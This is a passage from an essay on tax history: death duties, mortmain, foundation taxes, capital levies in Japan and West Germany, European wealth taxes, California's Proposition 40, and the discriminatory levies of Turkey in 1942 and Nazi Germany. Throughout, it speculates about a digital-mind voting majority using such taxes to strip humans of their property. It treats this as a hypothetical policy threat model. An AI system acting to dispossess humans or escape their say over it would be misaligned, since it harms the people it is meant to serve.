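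The example family would do worse, because it spends the whole yield on its shares. If it paid 40 per cent of their value at each death, the shares would fall from 500,000 to 300,000, then 180,000, then 108,000. Its yearly income would drop from 25,000 to 5,400 in three generations, even before any tax on the plot.

Most countries with such taxes exempt ordinary estates. In Britain each person can leave 325,000 pounds free of tax, plus 175,000 if a home goes to their children, so a couple can leave a million. If the example family's land and shares were worth a million pounds, it would owe nothing. But Anthony Gold's *A Premature Sigh Of Relief…* (2026), a note from a London law firm, points out that the government has frozen these thresholds until 2030/31, so more families will owe tax as prices rise. If that million grew by 3 per cent a year for 30 years and the rules stayed the same, the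 couple's heirs would owe about 656,000 on an estate of 2.4 million. A digital majority could tax a growing share of such estates by keeping the thresholds frozen for a century, without ever voting for a higher rate.

Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large inheritances more heavily than other wealth. They argue that people care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived as long as they planned. Taxing inheritances therefore discourages saving less than taxing the living would. They would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps on top of a grant to every baby, and both measures would help humans who own little. A digital majority could accept the argument about saving, adopt the tax and leave out the grant.

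### The dead hand

Medieval English lords had the same problem when tenants gave land to the Church. A tenant's heir had to pay the lord a sum called a relief before taking over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord could keep the land's profits until the heir came of age, and if there was no heir, the lord took the land back. An abbey never died, so once it held the land, the lord lost all these benefits. People called this kind of ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

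Some tenants exploited it by giving their land to a monastery and then holding it as the monastery's tenants. The 1217 reissue of Magna Carta forbade this. In 1279 a statute of Edward I barred religious houses from acquiring any land. If one did, the immediate lord had a year to seize the land, after which the right passed to the lord above him and eventually to the king. A statute of 1290, *Quia Emptores*, made it easier for free tenants to sell land but repeated that none of it should pass into mortmain.

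The Crown soon began selling licences that exempted buyers from the ban, so the Church kept acquiring land. In 1391 Parliament extended the rules to towns and guilds, which, like the Church, did not die, and to land that someone else held for the Church's benefit. In parts of France, a religious house had to name a "living and dying man" and owed the lord a payment whenever that man died.

Edward could restrict undying owners, such as abbeys, because he and his lords had the power and were losing money. In a digital society, the undying owners would make the law, so they would have to vote to tax themselves.

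### An artificial generation

Owners that do not die already include family trusts and foundations, which hold property for people who do not own them. Trammell and Patel expect these entities to receive a growing share of income after full automation, as rich people try to stop their descendants from spending the family fortune.

Germany taxes family foundations every 30 years as if their owners had died. Under the inheritance tax law, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Erbschaftsteuer- und Schenkungsteuergesetz* (1974), the 30 years run from the date a foundation first received property. StiftungsBrief's *Erbersatzsteuer auch für nicht rechtsfähige Familienstiftungen* (2016) describes the charge as a fictitious change of generation. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the tax in 1983, and the oldest foundations first owed it on 1 January 1984.

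The law treats the foundation roughly as if it were passing its wealth to two children. It exempts 800,000 euros and taxes the rest at the rate that would apply to half of it, from 7 per cent for small foundations to 30 per cent for the largest. A foundation with 10 million euros and no special reliefs would pay 19 per cent of 9.2 million, or about 1.75 million. It can spread this over up to 30 equal yearly payments at 5.5 per cent interest, according to the *Anleitung zur Steuererklärung* from Lower Saxony's tax office, the Landesamt für Steuern Niedersachsen. Each payment would be about 120,000 euros, which makes this inheritance tax much like a yearly wealth tax.

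Britain taxes most family trusts every ten years, at up to 6 per cent of the value above the tax-free threshold. Putting property into the trust usually incurs a tax of up to 20 per cent, and there is a further charge when property leaves.

| Owner | Top rate | How often | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| British family | 40% | every 30 years (assumed) | 1.7% |
| German family foundation | 30% | every 30 years | 1.2% |
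| British trust, after the entry charge | 6% | every 10 years | 0.6% |
| Undying owner under an ordinary estate tax | 40% | never | 0% |

Lawmakers can tax owners that never die, as Britain and Germany do. Britain taxes them at little more than a third of the rate a family pays. Germany comes much closer to equal treatment, because foundations there face the same range of rates as children who inherit.

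But the German charge has gaps that digital owners could use. It covers only foundations that mainly benefit a family, so the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owns a large optics company, doesn't pay it. A foundation that served a digital mind with no relatives might not pay it either. PwC's *No substitute inheritance tax liability for foreign family foundation without legal capacity* reports a ruling that spared a Swiss family foundation run from Germany. Reliefs for businesses are also generous. The Foundation for Family Businesses' *Family foundations* explains that a new foundation with no other wealth can receive a company of any size free of tax, if the company holds only qualifying assets and the foundation keeps the company and maintains its wage bill for long enough.

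American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this rule would hardly limit foundations' growth if returns were many times higher than 5 per cent. They suggest that governments could impose a spending minimum on people too, to stop the heaviest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Because such a rule doesn't depend on a death, it could apply to digital minds.

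### Heirs to a farm

Death taxes are hardest to pay when the wealth is in land and the heirs have little cash. From 1992 Britain exempted most farms completely. In October 2024 the government announced that it would limit the full exemption to the first million pounds of farm and business property. Farmers protested for more than a year, and in December 2025 the government raised the limit to 2.5 million. The Finance Act 2026 brought in the higher limit on 6 April 2026 (Withers, *Relief capped*, 2026). Heirs pay 20 per cent on property above the limit, instead of the usual 40. A couple can pass on 5 million pounds of such property untaxed, on top of their ordinary allowances.

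The change affects few farms. In *Inheritance tax reliefs threshold to rise to £2.5m for farmers and businesses* (2025), the UK government estimated that up to 185 estates with farm property would pay more in 2026–27, down from 375 under the earlier plan, and that the total would be up to 1,100 with other businesses included. About 85 per cent of estates claiming the farm relief would pay nothing extra. The government had called its previous estimates maximums because it had assumed that nobody would rearrange their affairs to avoid the tax. FarmingUK's *Farm inheritance tax stays as budget offers relief on fuel* (2026) reported that the next budget left the rules in place, although the farmers' union still wanted the government to abandon the reform.

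Suppose a single farmer dies owning 4 million pounds of farmland and nothing else. The first 2.5 million is exempt, and half relief reduces the remaining 1.5 million to 750,000. After the ordinary allowance of 325,000, the heirs owe 40 per cent of 425,000, or 170,000. They can pay in ten equal yearly instalments without interest, and at a discount rate of 5 per cent this delay saves them about a fifth of the bill. If the farm earns 1 per cent of its land value, or 40,000 a year, the instalments take 17,000 of that each year for ten years. The heirs would be short of money but could probably keep the farm. Heirs to an ordinary house can also pay over ten years, but they owe interest and must pay the balance at once if they sell.

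Many families try to reduce the tax before anyone dies. Gifts to individuals generally escape it if the giver lives for another seven years. British farmers have traditionally kept ownership of the farm while their children run it, according to FarmingUK's *Almost half of UK farmers have no succession plan despite tax shake-up* (2026), and the new rules have led many to consider handing over the land sooner. A farmer who gives land away but still benefits from it may leave a tax bill anyway. In a survey of 1,652 farmers by the insurer NFU Mutual, 49 per cent had no succession plan.

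Putting the farm in a trust would save tax mainly in later generations. The farmer would pay about 85,000 pounds at the start, and the trust would then pay up to 25,500 every ten years if the land's value and the allowances stayed the same. That comes to about 161,500 over the first 30 years, slightly less than the 170,000 the heirs would have paid. In each later 30-year period, the trust would pay 76,500, compared with another 170,000 for an ordinary family.

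A digital mind that owned the same farm would need none of this planning. Each time a human family sold a field to pay the tax, the buyer might be a digital mind, which would never have to sell for that reason. Human families could buy land too, but over several generations they would probably sell more to digital owners than they bought back.

### If people stopped dying

Critics of Trammell and Patel's proposal doubt that there would be many inheritances to tax. If AI can do all work, it may also cure ageing, and the richest humans would then live on alongside the AIs. Critics also warn that a death tax large enough to reduce inequality would badly distort people's behaviour.

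A cure would make the tax much less dangerous to humans and less useful for redistribution. If people lived 300 years on average, a 40 per cent tax would amount to about 0.17 per cent a year. If the yearly risk of death stayed at 1 in 2,000, roughly that of a young adult in western Europe, the expected cost would be about 0.02 per cent of a person's wealth a year.

But digital minds might come to own most things decades before anyone cures ageing, and taxing three generations of estates in the meantime would do lasting damage. The cure might also be expensive at first. People who couldn't afford it would keep dying and paying the tax, while richer people escaped both. The objection is therefore stronger against a fear about the distant future than against one about the first century. It also doesn't apply to most of Trammell and Patel's programme, because their main recommendation is a progressive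 tax on capital, which doesn't depend on anyone dying.

### When does a copy die?

Most American states define death using terms from the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law of 1981. Under the act, a person is dead when their breathing and circulation, or all functions of their entire brain, have stopped irreversibly. If courts applied this to digital minds by analogy, deleting a mind that had a backup would not count as death, because somebody could restart it. But if a scan destroyed a human brain to copy it, that brain would have stopped irreversibly. Estate tax could then take up to 40 per cent of the person's estate, even though the upload remembered owning it.

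Lawmakers could instead treat the upload as the same person, which seems fairer to someone who doesn't feel that they have died. Anyone who could afford a scan would then escape the tax by uploading shortly before death, and only people who couldn't afford one or didn't want one would pay. If a scan left the body alive, two people would remember earning the same money and would dispute who owned it. If the law let the upload keep it all, the body could later die owning nothing.

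Taxing every deletion as a death would raise little money. Hanson imagined brain emulations making copies that work for a few hours and then end, and such copies would not need to own anything. A richer copy could give its property to another copy before deletion. A rule like Britain's, which can tax gifts made in the seven years before death, would hardly stop this, since a mind that doesn't age can easily wait. A copy could also have itself archived instead of deleted, and lawmakers would have to decide how long a mind could stay switched off before its heirs owed the tax.

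Charging every owner once every 30 years, as Germany charges family foundations, would avoid the need to define death. A human family would need credit for any tax it had paid at a recent death, or it could pay twice in a few years. Lawmakers would also have to count the 30 years from when the property was last taxed, so that a digital mind couldn't delay the tax by giving everything to a new copy in year 29.

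## What general capital levies and wealth taxes have taken

A capital levy takes a share of everything people own on a single date, so an owner who never died would have to pay it, unlike an inheritance tax. Several governments imposed such levies after the two world wars, some at rates far above those of any modern wealth tax.

### A levy nobody sees coming

Suppose a government announces today that everyone owes 20 per cent of the shares they held last month. The example family has a fifth less to spend each year, as it would under a 25 per cent consumption tax. It can't reduce the bill by spending faster or moving abroad, because the bill depends on what it held last month. Anything it saves from now on earns as much as before. So in theory, the levy raises money without discouraging anyone from saving or investing.

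A one-off levy works only if people believe the government won't repeat it. If owners see a one in ten chance each year of another 20 per cent levy, their average loss is the same as under a 2 per cent yearly wealth tax, and they have much the same reasons to spend their wealth or leave.

Governments find it hard to promise convincingly that a capital levy won't be repeated. O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, points out that a second levy is easier once the state has worked out how to value everyone's property. Governments made their promises about inflation more believable by handing interest rates to independent central banks, but he finds it hard to imagine an elected government giving up control of taxes in the same way. Michael Keen, writing for the IMF (2013), warned that a levy could also make investors doubt other tax promises, such as the right to deduct depreciation on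 past investments.

The economist Barry Eichengreen argued in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) that a levy shouldn't reduce saving, even if the government might repeat it, as long as people know in advance which emergencies would lead to a levy, can verify that such an emergency has happened, and trust that the government didn't cause it. A ruinous war meets these conditions fairly well. A shortage of land or power in a digital society might not, because digital minds could create the shortage by copying themselves and then use it to justify a levy.

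### The levies of the 1920s

Eichengreen argued that in practice, property owners in a democracy resist a levy and delay it. During the delay, they move their money abroad and the emergency that justified the levy passes.

By O'Donovan's account, the levies in Germany and Austria after the First World War set off substantial capital flight. In Hungary, big landowners and smaller farmers united against the levy, and the government soon repealed it. Czechoslovakia's 1920 law raised only about half of what the government had expected.

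*Taxing Wealth & Enrichment* (Brassac, 2026) explains that Eichengreen still counted the Czechoslovak levy as a marginal success. The government acted quickly, controlled the movement of capital and set the money aside for the costs of founding a new country. The levy also targeted a small ethnic German minority, so it was less general than it looked. Eichengreen thought Italy came closer to a successful levy than any other country in the 1920s, but that it really taxed income from capital.

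### Japan under occupation

Japan's levy was much harsher. *The Capital Levy Law* (1946) has the emperor's signature and records the consent of the Diet, Japan's parliament, but an American-led occupation was giving the government orders at the time. The law, dated 11 November 1946, taxed what people had owned on 3 March, eight months earlier. It treated most gifts made since mid-November 1945 as if the giver still owned them. When someone had sold property unreasonably cheaply, it also treated the discount as if the seller still owned it.

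Owners had little chance to hide money before the assessment date for Japan's capital levy. A history by Japan's Ministry of Finance describes the emergency measures of 16 February 1946, which froze bank deposits, forced people to exchange their banknotes for new ones and included checks on assets. The measures were mainly meant to stop inflation, but they also left a record of who owned what about two weeks before the assessment date.

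The first 100,000 yen of a household's wealth was free of tax. The rate was 25 per cent on the next 10,000 and rose in steps to 90 per cent on anything above 15 million.

| Household's wealth in yen | Levy | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 200,000 | 41,000 | 21% |
| 1 million | 541,000 | 54% |
| 15 million | 12.1 million | 81% |

The example family's plot and shares are worth 1 million in total. On the same scale, the family would owe 541,000, which is more than its shares are worth. It would lose its whole cash income by selling them, and would still have to raise 41,000 by borrowing against its home or selling it.

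O'Donovan reports that the levy fell mainly on the richest 2 or 3 per cent of Japanese society and raised over a tenth of national income in the year the government collected it. To discourage owners from declaring low values, the government could buy any asset at the price the owner had put on it. Harberger later proposed a similar rule for property taxes, but in Japan only the state could buy.

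Hirota's *Capital Levy and the Dissolution of Landlordism* (1992) follows three of Japan's big landlord families. One had nearly all its wealth in land. Another, the Nezu family, had been selling land and buying securities, and the third had done some of both. None of them managed to use rising inflation to reduce the burden of the levy. Land reform was taking their estates at the same time, and all three lost their standing as propertied families.

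The Nezu family's securities did not protect it from the levy. Moving from land to shares in good time would protect the example household from a land value tax, but not from a levy on all wealth. The landlords lost their position, but the levy was designed to leave every family something to live on. It exempted furniture, clothes, family graves and the first 100,000 yen.

Eichengreen concluded that capital levies succeed only in cases like Japan's, where important parts of the democratic process are suspended and an outside power takes the blame. Owners there could not delay the levy, weaken it or vote out the people who wanted it. If he is right, heavy levies have failed elsewhere because owners had political power, and humans in a digital society might have little of it.

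### Half of everything, over thirty years

West Germany is the main evidence against Eichengreen. In 1952 its own parliament, not the Allies, imposed a levy of 50 per cent on the net wealth that owners had held on 21 June 1948. The law was known as the equalisation of burdens. O'Donovan describes it as the result of complicated bargaining within a new democracy, and criticises Eichengreen's survey for leaving out every European levy after 1945.

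The 50 percent rate was partly symbolic. Some Germans had lost everything to bombing and expulsion while others had lost nothing, and a charge of half suggested that the two groups were sharing the loss equally. The money helped pay for pensions, loans, social housing and eventually compensation for lost property.

The payment terms were much gentler than the rate. Owners paid in quarterly instalments, with interest, until 1979, and could get discounts or delays if they were old, disabled or unemployed, or if their wealth had fallen below a certain level. Half of a fortune spread evenly over 30 years is about 1.7 per cent of the original fortune a year, before interest. The example family would owe 500,000, or about 16,700 a year out of its 25,000 income. That would be severe at first, but if its share income grew by 5 per cent a year, the proportion of income taken by the instalments would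 fall from two thirds to one third in 14 years.

West Germany's levy took a shrinking share of national income because the economy grew fast while the instalments stayed fixed. By Brassac's figures, the levy raised an average of 2.2 per cent of national income a year in the 1950s, 0.9 per cent in the 1960s and 0.3 per cent in the 1970s. O'Donovan found no notable capital flight, though he notes that exchange controls made it hard to move money abroad.

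Eichengreen was wrong that no democracy could make a large levy work, but he was probably right about the kind of levy that owners with votes will accept. West German owners kept their property and could pay the levy out of rising incomes, whereas the Japanese landlords, who lacked the West Germans' bargaining power, ceased to exist as a class.

The French levy of 1945 shows how voters can soften a tax with high rates. The rates went up to 20 per cent on wealth and 100 per cent on wartime gains, but Brassac calculates that, after deductions, the charge on wealth came to only 3.7 per cent of the taxable total. Parliament favoured families and farmers, and some wealthy Parisians with country estates also claimed the farmers' deduction.

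Inflation then reduced the levy's real yield much further. Prices were rising by about 50 per cent a year, so a fixed bill lost a third of its real value in one year and more than half in two, and taxpayers gained by paying late. Parliament shortened the payment periods in response, but payments still fell from 2.1 per cent of national income in 1946 to 0.3 per cent in 1948. Brassac nevertheless judges the levy fairly successful, because the government had expected to raise only a modest sum and managed to record most of the country's private wealth. Belgium's simpler levy, a flat 5 per cent payable over seven years, raised the equivalent of 21 per cent of its 1945 national income, compared with about 12 per cent for the French levy.

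A digital government would probably have fewer of these difficulties. It might be able to value everyone's property and pass the tax within a day, leaving owners no time to move their capital abroad. Inflation would not erode the owners' tax bills if the law indexed them to prices.

### Why Europe gave up its yearly wealth taxes

Scheuer and Slemrod (2020), in *Taxing Our Wealth*, count twelve European countries that taxed net wealth every year in 1990. Only Norway, Spain and Switzerland still did so when they wrote. France replaced its tax in 2018 with one on real estate alone. Governments abandoned most of these taxes even though they were mild compared with the post-war levies, with an average top rate of about 1 per cent.

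Tax competition was one reason. Saez and Zucman, in *Progressive Wealth Taxation*, write that a rich Parisian could end his French wealth tax immediately by moving to London, and that until recently governments did not share information about money hidden offshore. The taxes also started at fairly low levels of wealth, so they fell on people with valuable property but little cash. And tax offices relied on owners to declare their own wealth instead of collecting the figures from banks.

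Governments responded to complaints by exempting particular assets, which made the taxes less fair and harder to defend. Sweden exempted large family-controlled firms but taxed middle-class houses and savings, so critics could say that the richest people paid least. Germany's constitutional court objected in 1995 that the country's wealth tax treated real estate and financial assets unequally.

Saez and Zucman, who have both advised American presidential campaigns on the idea, think a modern tax could avoid these problems with a high threshold, no exemptions, automatic reporting and a charge that continues for some years after people move abroad. Scheuer and Slemrod are more cautious, because no country has tried a tax of that design. They report that studies of the European taxes often, though not always, find large changes in behaviour, including avoidance, evasion and lower saving. In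 an extreme case, owners could avoid Florida's tax on financial assets by putting their investments in a trust in December and taking them out in January. People called it a voluntary tax, and the state repealed it in 2007.

Switzerland's tax has lasted, and it raises more than any of the others, about 1.1 per cent of national output in 2018. It is also one of the least likely to erode large fortunes. Top rates that year ranged from 0.1 per cent in the canton of Nidwalden to 1.1 per cent in Geneva, and were below 0.5 per cent in most cantonal capitals. At 0.5 per cent, the example family would owe at most 5,000 a year on its 1 million, a fifth of its income. Some cantons also limit wealth and income taxes together to a share of the taxpayer's income. The Swiss mostly don't tax gains on shares or inheritances from parents, so the wealth tax partly replaces those taxes. Voters have repeatedly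 supported it, and wealth in Switzerland remains highly concentrated.

Disputes in 2025 changed little. In September, Norway's Labour party, which supports the country's wealth tax, won an election in which the tax was a main issue. In October, the French National Assembly voted against Zucman's proposal for a yearly minimum tax of 2 per cent on fortunes above 100 million euros. In November, about 78 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a 50 per cent federal tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

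### California's two hundred billionaires

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-off 5 per cent levy on the roughly 200 residents worth more than a billion dollars. CBS News reported that it would have exempted real estate and some retirement assets, and that its supporters expected it to raise 100 billion dollars over five years, mostly for healthcare.

California's billionaire levy, Proposition 40, lost by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Billionaires spent 378 million dollars against it, less than 0.4 per cent of what the tax was supposed to take from them. The campaign in favour raised 33.5 million. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Legislators can't override the ban, though voters could undo it in a later ballot,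 according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins*. The healthcare union behind the levy says it will try again in 2028.

The levy's designers tried to prevent people from leaving by backdating it to cover anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026. But Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won* reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada shortly before that date. He then gave 102 million dollars to the campaign against the tax. A Stanford study cited by CBS News estimated that departures had already removed about 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth from the tax, and that the levy might raise only about 30 billion dollars.

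Money was only one reason the levy failed. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union opposed it, partly because California depends heavily on income tax from the rich and could lose that revenue if they left. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported it. On the same day, voters extended a higher income tax rate on people earning more than $371,000, so they were not against taxing the rich in general.

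### Would humans keep their voice?

Wealthy minorities with political influence have usually defeated such taxes, weakened them or got them repealed. Iceland and Ireland, for example, each extended a temporary wealth tax after the 2008 financial crisis, but both met a backlash and let the taxes expire soon afterwards. O'Donovan thinks voters' doubts about taxing wealth may be what stops a democracy from repeating a levy.

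Humans would be a far larger group than California's billionaires, but they could still be a small minority of voters if digital minds were the majority. If most digital minds earned little more than their running costs, a levy with a threshold as high as Japan's might fall almost entirely on humans and a few rich digital minds. Lawmakers would not have to name either group in the law, and most digital voters would owe nothing.

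The billionaires won because they had money, could threaten to leave and paid income tax that the state needed. Humans might also start with plenty of money, although nobody knows whether an advertising campaign would persuade digital voters. Their threat to leave would be weak, because they would have nowhere to go if digital minds governed everywhere, and any land they left would still be taxed. A state funded by taxes from the digital economy would not need their income tax.

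If the vote took place while humans were still a majority of voters, they could negotiate long instalments and hardship relief, as West German owners did. They could also pass a measure like Proposition 42, but a digital majority could later repeal it by an ordinary vote unless the constitution made that harder.

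## Levies aimed at minorities: Turkey in 1942 and Nazi Germany

On 11 November 1942 Turkey's parliament passed a one-off wealth tax whose text did not mention religion, but officials charged Greeks, Armenians and Jews at least four times the rate they charged Muslims. Nazi Germany had by then taken most of what its Jewish population owned, much of it through ordinary tax offices. Both governments used taxes to strip minorities of their property, and some people fear a digital majority would do the same to humans. However, both governments were hostile to these minorities, while digital lawmakers might only be indifferent to humans.

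### Secret rates in Istanbul

Turkey stayed out of the Second World War until its last months but had mobilised about a million men. The government printed money to pay for them, and prices soared. Newspapers accused non-Muslim merchants of hoarding and profiteering, and the government presented the tax as a way to recover wartime profits. The prime minister, Şükrü Saraçoğlu, also wanted to eliminate the foreigners who, he said, dominated the market. Bianet's *Eighty years after Wealth Tax* quotes him as saying that doing so would "give the Turkish market to the Turks."

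Much of what historians know about the assessments comes from Faik Ökte, who was director of finance for Istanbul province and wrote a book about the tax in 1951. A review of the English translation, *Faik Ökte, The Tragedy of the Turkish Capital Tax*, calls it a "forthright and meticulously documented confession". *Political Economy, Firm Survival and Entrepreneurship in Turkey* (Ağır and Artunç, 2017) reports the rates he gave for the largest group of taxpayers, which included rich merchants and producers. Muslims were to pay an eighth of their estimated income for the previous year, and non-Muslims half. Dönmes, a community descended from Jewish converts to Islam, had a rate in between. Foreigners paid the Muslim rate because their consulates had pressured the government.

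At those rates, the example family would owe 3,125 on its 25,000 of share income if it were Muslim and 12,500 if it were not. The higher bill would be a hardship, but the family would still own its home and all its shares. The ruin came from how officials estimated people's incomes and how little time they gave them to pay.

Turkey had few records of what people earned. Officials gathered scraps of information from banks, other merchants and committees of Muslim politicians and tradesmen, and guessed the rest. Grudges and political quarrels influenced the guesses. Some bureaucrats had suggested making more taxpayers declare their incomes. Ökte thought this could have prevented the discrimination, but the government rejected the idea.

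In an interview for Centropa, an archive of Jewish family histories, Güler Orgun recalled that her father had 30,000 lira of capital and received a tax bill for the same amount. If officials used the non-Muslim rate, they must have put his yearly income at 60,000 lira, twice his capital. She thought his bill was relatively low because he had taken a Turkish name. He managed to pay, but officials took the beds and cupboards from her grandmother's house.

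The government billed 114,368 people a total of 465 million lira. The average bill was 12 to 15 times the country's yearly output per person. Non-Muslims owed 83 per cent of the amount billed in Istanbul, where Christians and Jews had made up about a quarter of the population in 1935.

People had two weeks to pay in cash. They could not challenge a bill in court, only petition the administration that had issued it. According to Ağır and Artunç, 24,316 petitions reduced the total by just over 19 million lira, or about 4 per cent, and most of the reductions corrected factual mistakes or duplicate bills. If a taxpayer missed the deadline, officials could also seize the property of relatives who lived with him.

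Owners had few ways to put their property out of reach. Sellers of real estate had to prove they did not owe the tax, and if they did, the tax office took the payment. Some owners transferred buildings to Muslim acquaintances for a year, but the acquaintances refused to return them.

The government sent about 1,400 defaulters, almost all of them non-Muslims, to labour camps. They cleared snow from the roads at Aşkale, in eastern Turkey. Bianet reports that 21 people died still owing the tax.

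In September 1943 the government excused some small taxpayers. On 15 March 1944 it abolished the tax, released the prisoners and wrote off the unpaid bills, so it never collected the full 465 million. The remaining debts were hard to collect, the foreign press had criticised the tax, and Turkey wanted better relations with the Allies as Germany began to lose the war. The repeal did not return what people had already paid or sold.

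Historians disagree about the motive. Küre Ansiklopedi's *Wealth Tax* notes that some researchers see a deliberate policy of transferring wealth to Turks, while others see a weak administration responding to a wartime emergency. An emergency could explain a sudden tax and some assessments that were wild guesses, but not why officials kept separate lists for non-Muslims or why Muslims with the same income owed a quarter as much.

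### Who got the property

The scholar Ayhan Aktar examined the deeds for real estate that Istanbul owners sold to pay the tax during its first six months. Jews had owned almost 40 per cent of it by value, Armenians 30 per cent and Greeks about 12 per cent. Muslims bought 68 per cent of what non-Muslims sold, and state and municipal enterprises bought another 30 per cent. The properties sold for more on average than others at the time, probably because they were better buildings, so average prices don't measure how much the sellers lost by having to sell quickly.

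To study what happened to businesses, Ağır and Artunç collected the Istanbul Chamber of Commerce's directories for 1929, 1935, 1938, 1941, 1944 and 1950. They inferred the owners' communities from their names, then checked which firms reappeared from one directory to the next, allowing for differences in size, industry and age.

Muslim and non-Muslim firms survived about equally well between 1935 and 1941, but between 1941 and 1944 non-Muslim firms were on average 9 percentage points less likely to survive. The gap was 12 to 16 points among firms that first appeared in the 1929 directory. Firms with more capital survived better, perhaps because their owners could find the cash in time. Meanwhile, Muslims' share of new firms rose from about half to more than 80 per cent.

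Ağır and Artunç checked whether non-Muslims had put their firms in Muslim friends' names until the tax ended, which might have made these figures misleading. They searched the 1950 directory for the addresses, telephone numbers and surnames of the non-Muslim firms that had closed. At least 91 per cent had not come back, and many of their premises had gone to unrelated firms.

The tax's effect is harder to separate from that of other wartime measures against the same people. In May 1941 the government began conscripting non-Muslim men, including elderly ones, for unarmed labour service. A shopkeeper who spent a year building roads might have lost his business even without the tax. The conscription fell partly within the same gap between directories, so it may account for some of the 9 points.

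*The Wealth Tax of 1942 and the Disappearance of Non-Muslim Enterprises* (Ağır and Artunç, 2019) concludes that the tax replaced older, more productive firms with weaker ones and harmed economic growth. The directories it uses list neither output nor profits, so the claim about productivity rests mainly on which firms survived recessions. But many of the new Muslim-owned firms closed within a few years.

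The study also offers a small test of Guive Assadi's argument that an attack on one group's property frightens other owners. Manufacturers have the most to fear from a repeat because they must commit money for years. The share of new firms that went into manufacturing fell by 2 percentage points in every community, and by 10 points among corporations, and had not recovered by 1950. Muslim owners may have become a little more cautious too. But that did not stop the government from imposing the tax, and many of them had bought the property.

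### Germany's tax on leaving

Germany introduced its Reich Flight Tax in December 1931, more than a year before Hitler came to power. A banking crisis had driven money out of the country, and the government wanted to keep rich people from taking their fortunes abroad. Emigrants who owned more than 200,000 Reichsmarks, or earned more than 20,000 a year, had to pay a quarter of their wealth.

The Nazis kept the tax and sharply lowered the threshold, so that it also fell on middle-class Jews who were trying to escape them. *Fiscal Destruction* (Ritschl 2019) shows that emigrants then lost less to the tax than to the currency rules. An emigrant's remaining money went into a blocked account, and the central bank would convert only part of it into foreign currency. The table gives the paper's estimates of how much an emigrant lost.

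| Year | Flight tax | Share of remaining money converted | Total loss on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1934 | 25% | 80% | 40% |
| 1935 | 25% | 35% | 74% |
| 1936 | 25% | 19% | 86% |
| 1937 | 25% | 10% | 92.5% |

A family that left in 1937 with 100,000 Reichsmarks paid 25,000 in flight tax. The other 75,000 went into a blocked account, and the family could take only 7,500 of it abroad. The tax rate had not changed since 1931. Over the five years, emigrants lost about 250 million Reichsmarks to the tax and twice as much to the blocked accounts.

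The yearly figures are rough. Ritschl assumes that the central bank treated Jews no worse than other people with blocked money. He considers this plainly untrue, so the real losses may have been larger. He also cites the historian Frank Bajohr's estimates of only 20 per cent lost in 1933 and 65 per cent in 1934. By 1936, according to both sets of figures, leaving cost people most of what they owned.

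Officials had considerable discretion over emigrants. Anyone who broke the currency rules could lose everything they owned, and Hamburg's foreign exchange office began early to treat Jews who wanted to leave as suspected smugglers. It seized property on top of the flight tax. The economist who had devised this system was promoted to Berlin, and the whole country adopted it in 1936.

Until 1938 Germany had no special tax on the wealth of Jews who stayed, which gave them a financial reason not to leave. This worked against the government's policy of encouraging them to emigrate. Late in 1938, when many more were desperate to go, officials cut the supply of foreign currency to almost nothing.

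### The register and the levy

On 26 April 1938 the German government ordered Jews to declare everything they owned if it came to more than 5,000 Reichsmarks. In the November pogrom, mobs attacked Jewish homes, shops and synagogues across the country. On 12 November, Hermann Göring signed a decree that made German Jews pay a billion Reichsmarks as "atonement" for their supposed hostility to the German people.

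Tax offices already had the declarations, so they could send out bills at once. They charged 20 per cent of the declared wealth, in four instalments. This would not raise the billion, and in October 1939 the government added a fifth instalment, which brought the rate to 25 per cent. The levy eventually raised about 1.13 billion in Germany, not counting Austria and other annexed territory.

The rules for valuing property made the levy heavier than it looked. Owners had to use the price their property would normally fetch, without allowing for personal circumstances. If a man was forced to sell a shop normally worth 100,000 Reichsmarks for 50,000, a levy of 25,000 would be a quarter of the normal value but half of what he received.

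In November 1941 another order stripped Jews who had left Germany of their citizenship and confiscated whatever they still had there, even if they had paid every tax. It also applied to any Jew who left later, and the government was by then deporting Jews to ghettos and death camps.

According to Ritschl's 2019 column, Jews in Germany owned about 4.5 billion Reichsmarks in early 1938, of which the state took about 2.65 billion, or 58 per cent, through taxes and confiscation. Earlier emigrants had lost about 78 per cent. Those who stayed also lost some of the remaining 42 per cent. They had lost their jobs and businesses and spent part of it on staying alive, and private buyers got part of it by paying far less than the property was worth. The figures for what the state took come from a report that former finance ministry officials compiled for the Allies in 1947, and those for 1944 are partly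 budget forecasts.

Nazi officials had expected to seize much more. They believed that Jews, who were 0.77 per cent of the population in 1933, owned up to a fifth of the country's wealth. Ritschl estimates that Jews owned between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent of privately held buildings, land and equipment. *Was Nazi Germany an Accommodating Dictatorship* likewise argues that the historian Götz Aly exaggerated how far plunder paid for the war.

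The German case weakens one reassuring argument about digital minds, that humans will eventually own so little that nobody will bother to take it. German Jews owned little compared with the whole economy, and the government took it anyway. Other owners had little reason to fear being next, because the decrees identified the victims by descent. Digital minds could be equally confident that a tax on humans would never apply to them.

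### The steps compared

| Step | Turkey | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Register property | Few records, so officials guessed | Jews had to declare their assets from April 1938 |
| Classify owners | Secretly, by religion | Openly, by descent |
| Set the bill | Officials' estimates, with no appeal | Fixed rate on normal market value |
| Demand cash | Within two weeks | Four instalments, then a fifth |
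| Block escape | Tax offices took the proceeds of sales | Flight tax and blocked accounts |
| Pass property on | Mostly to Muslims and public enterprises | To non-Jewish buyers and the state |

The German government needed less discretion than the Turkish one to set its levy, because it had a register and was willing to name its victims in a decree. Its accurate records made the levy easier to collect, although such records normally protect taxpayers by letting them prove that a bill is wrong. Digital tax offices would probably have excellent records, so humans might be at little risk of wildly wrong bills but still face a very efficient levy.

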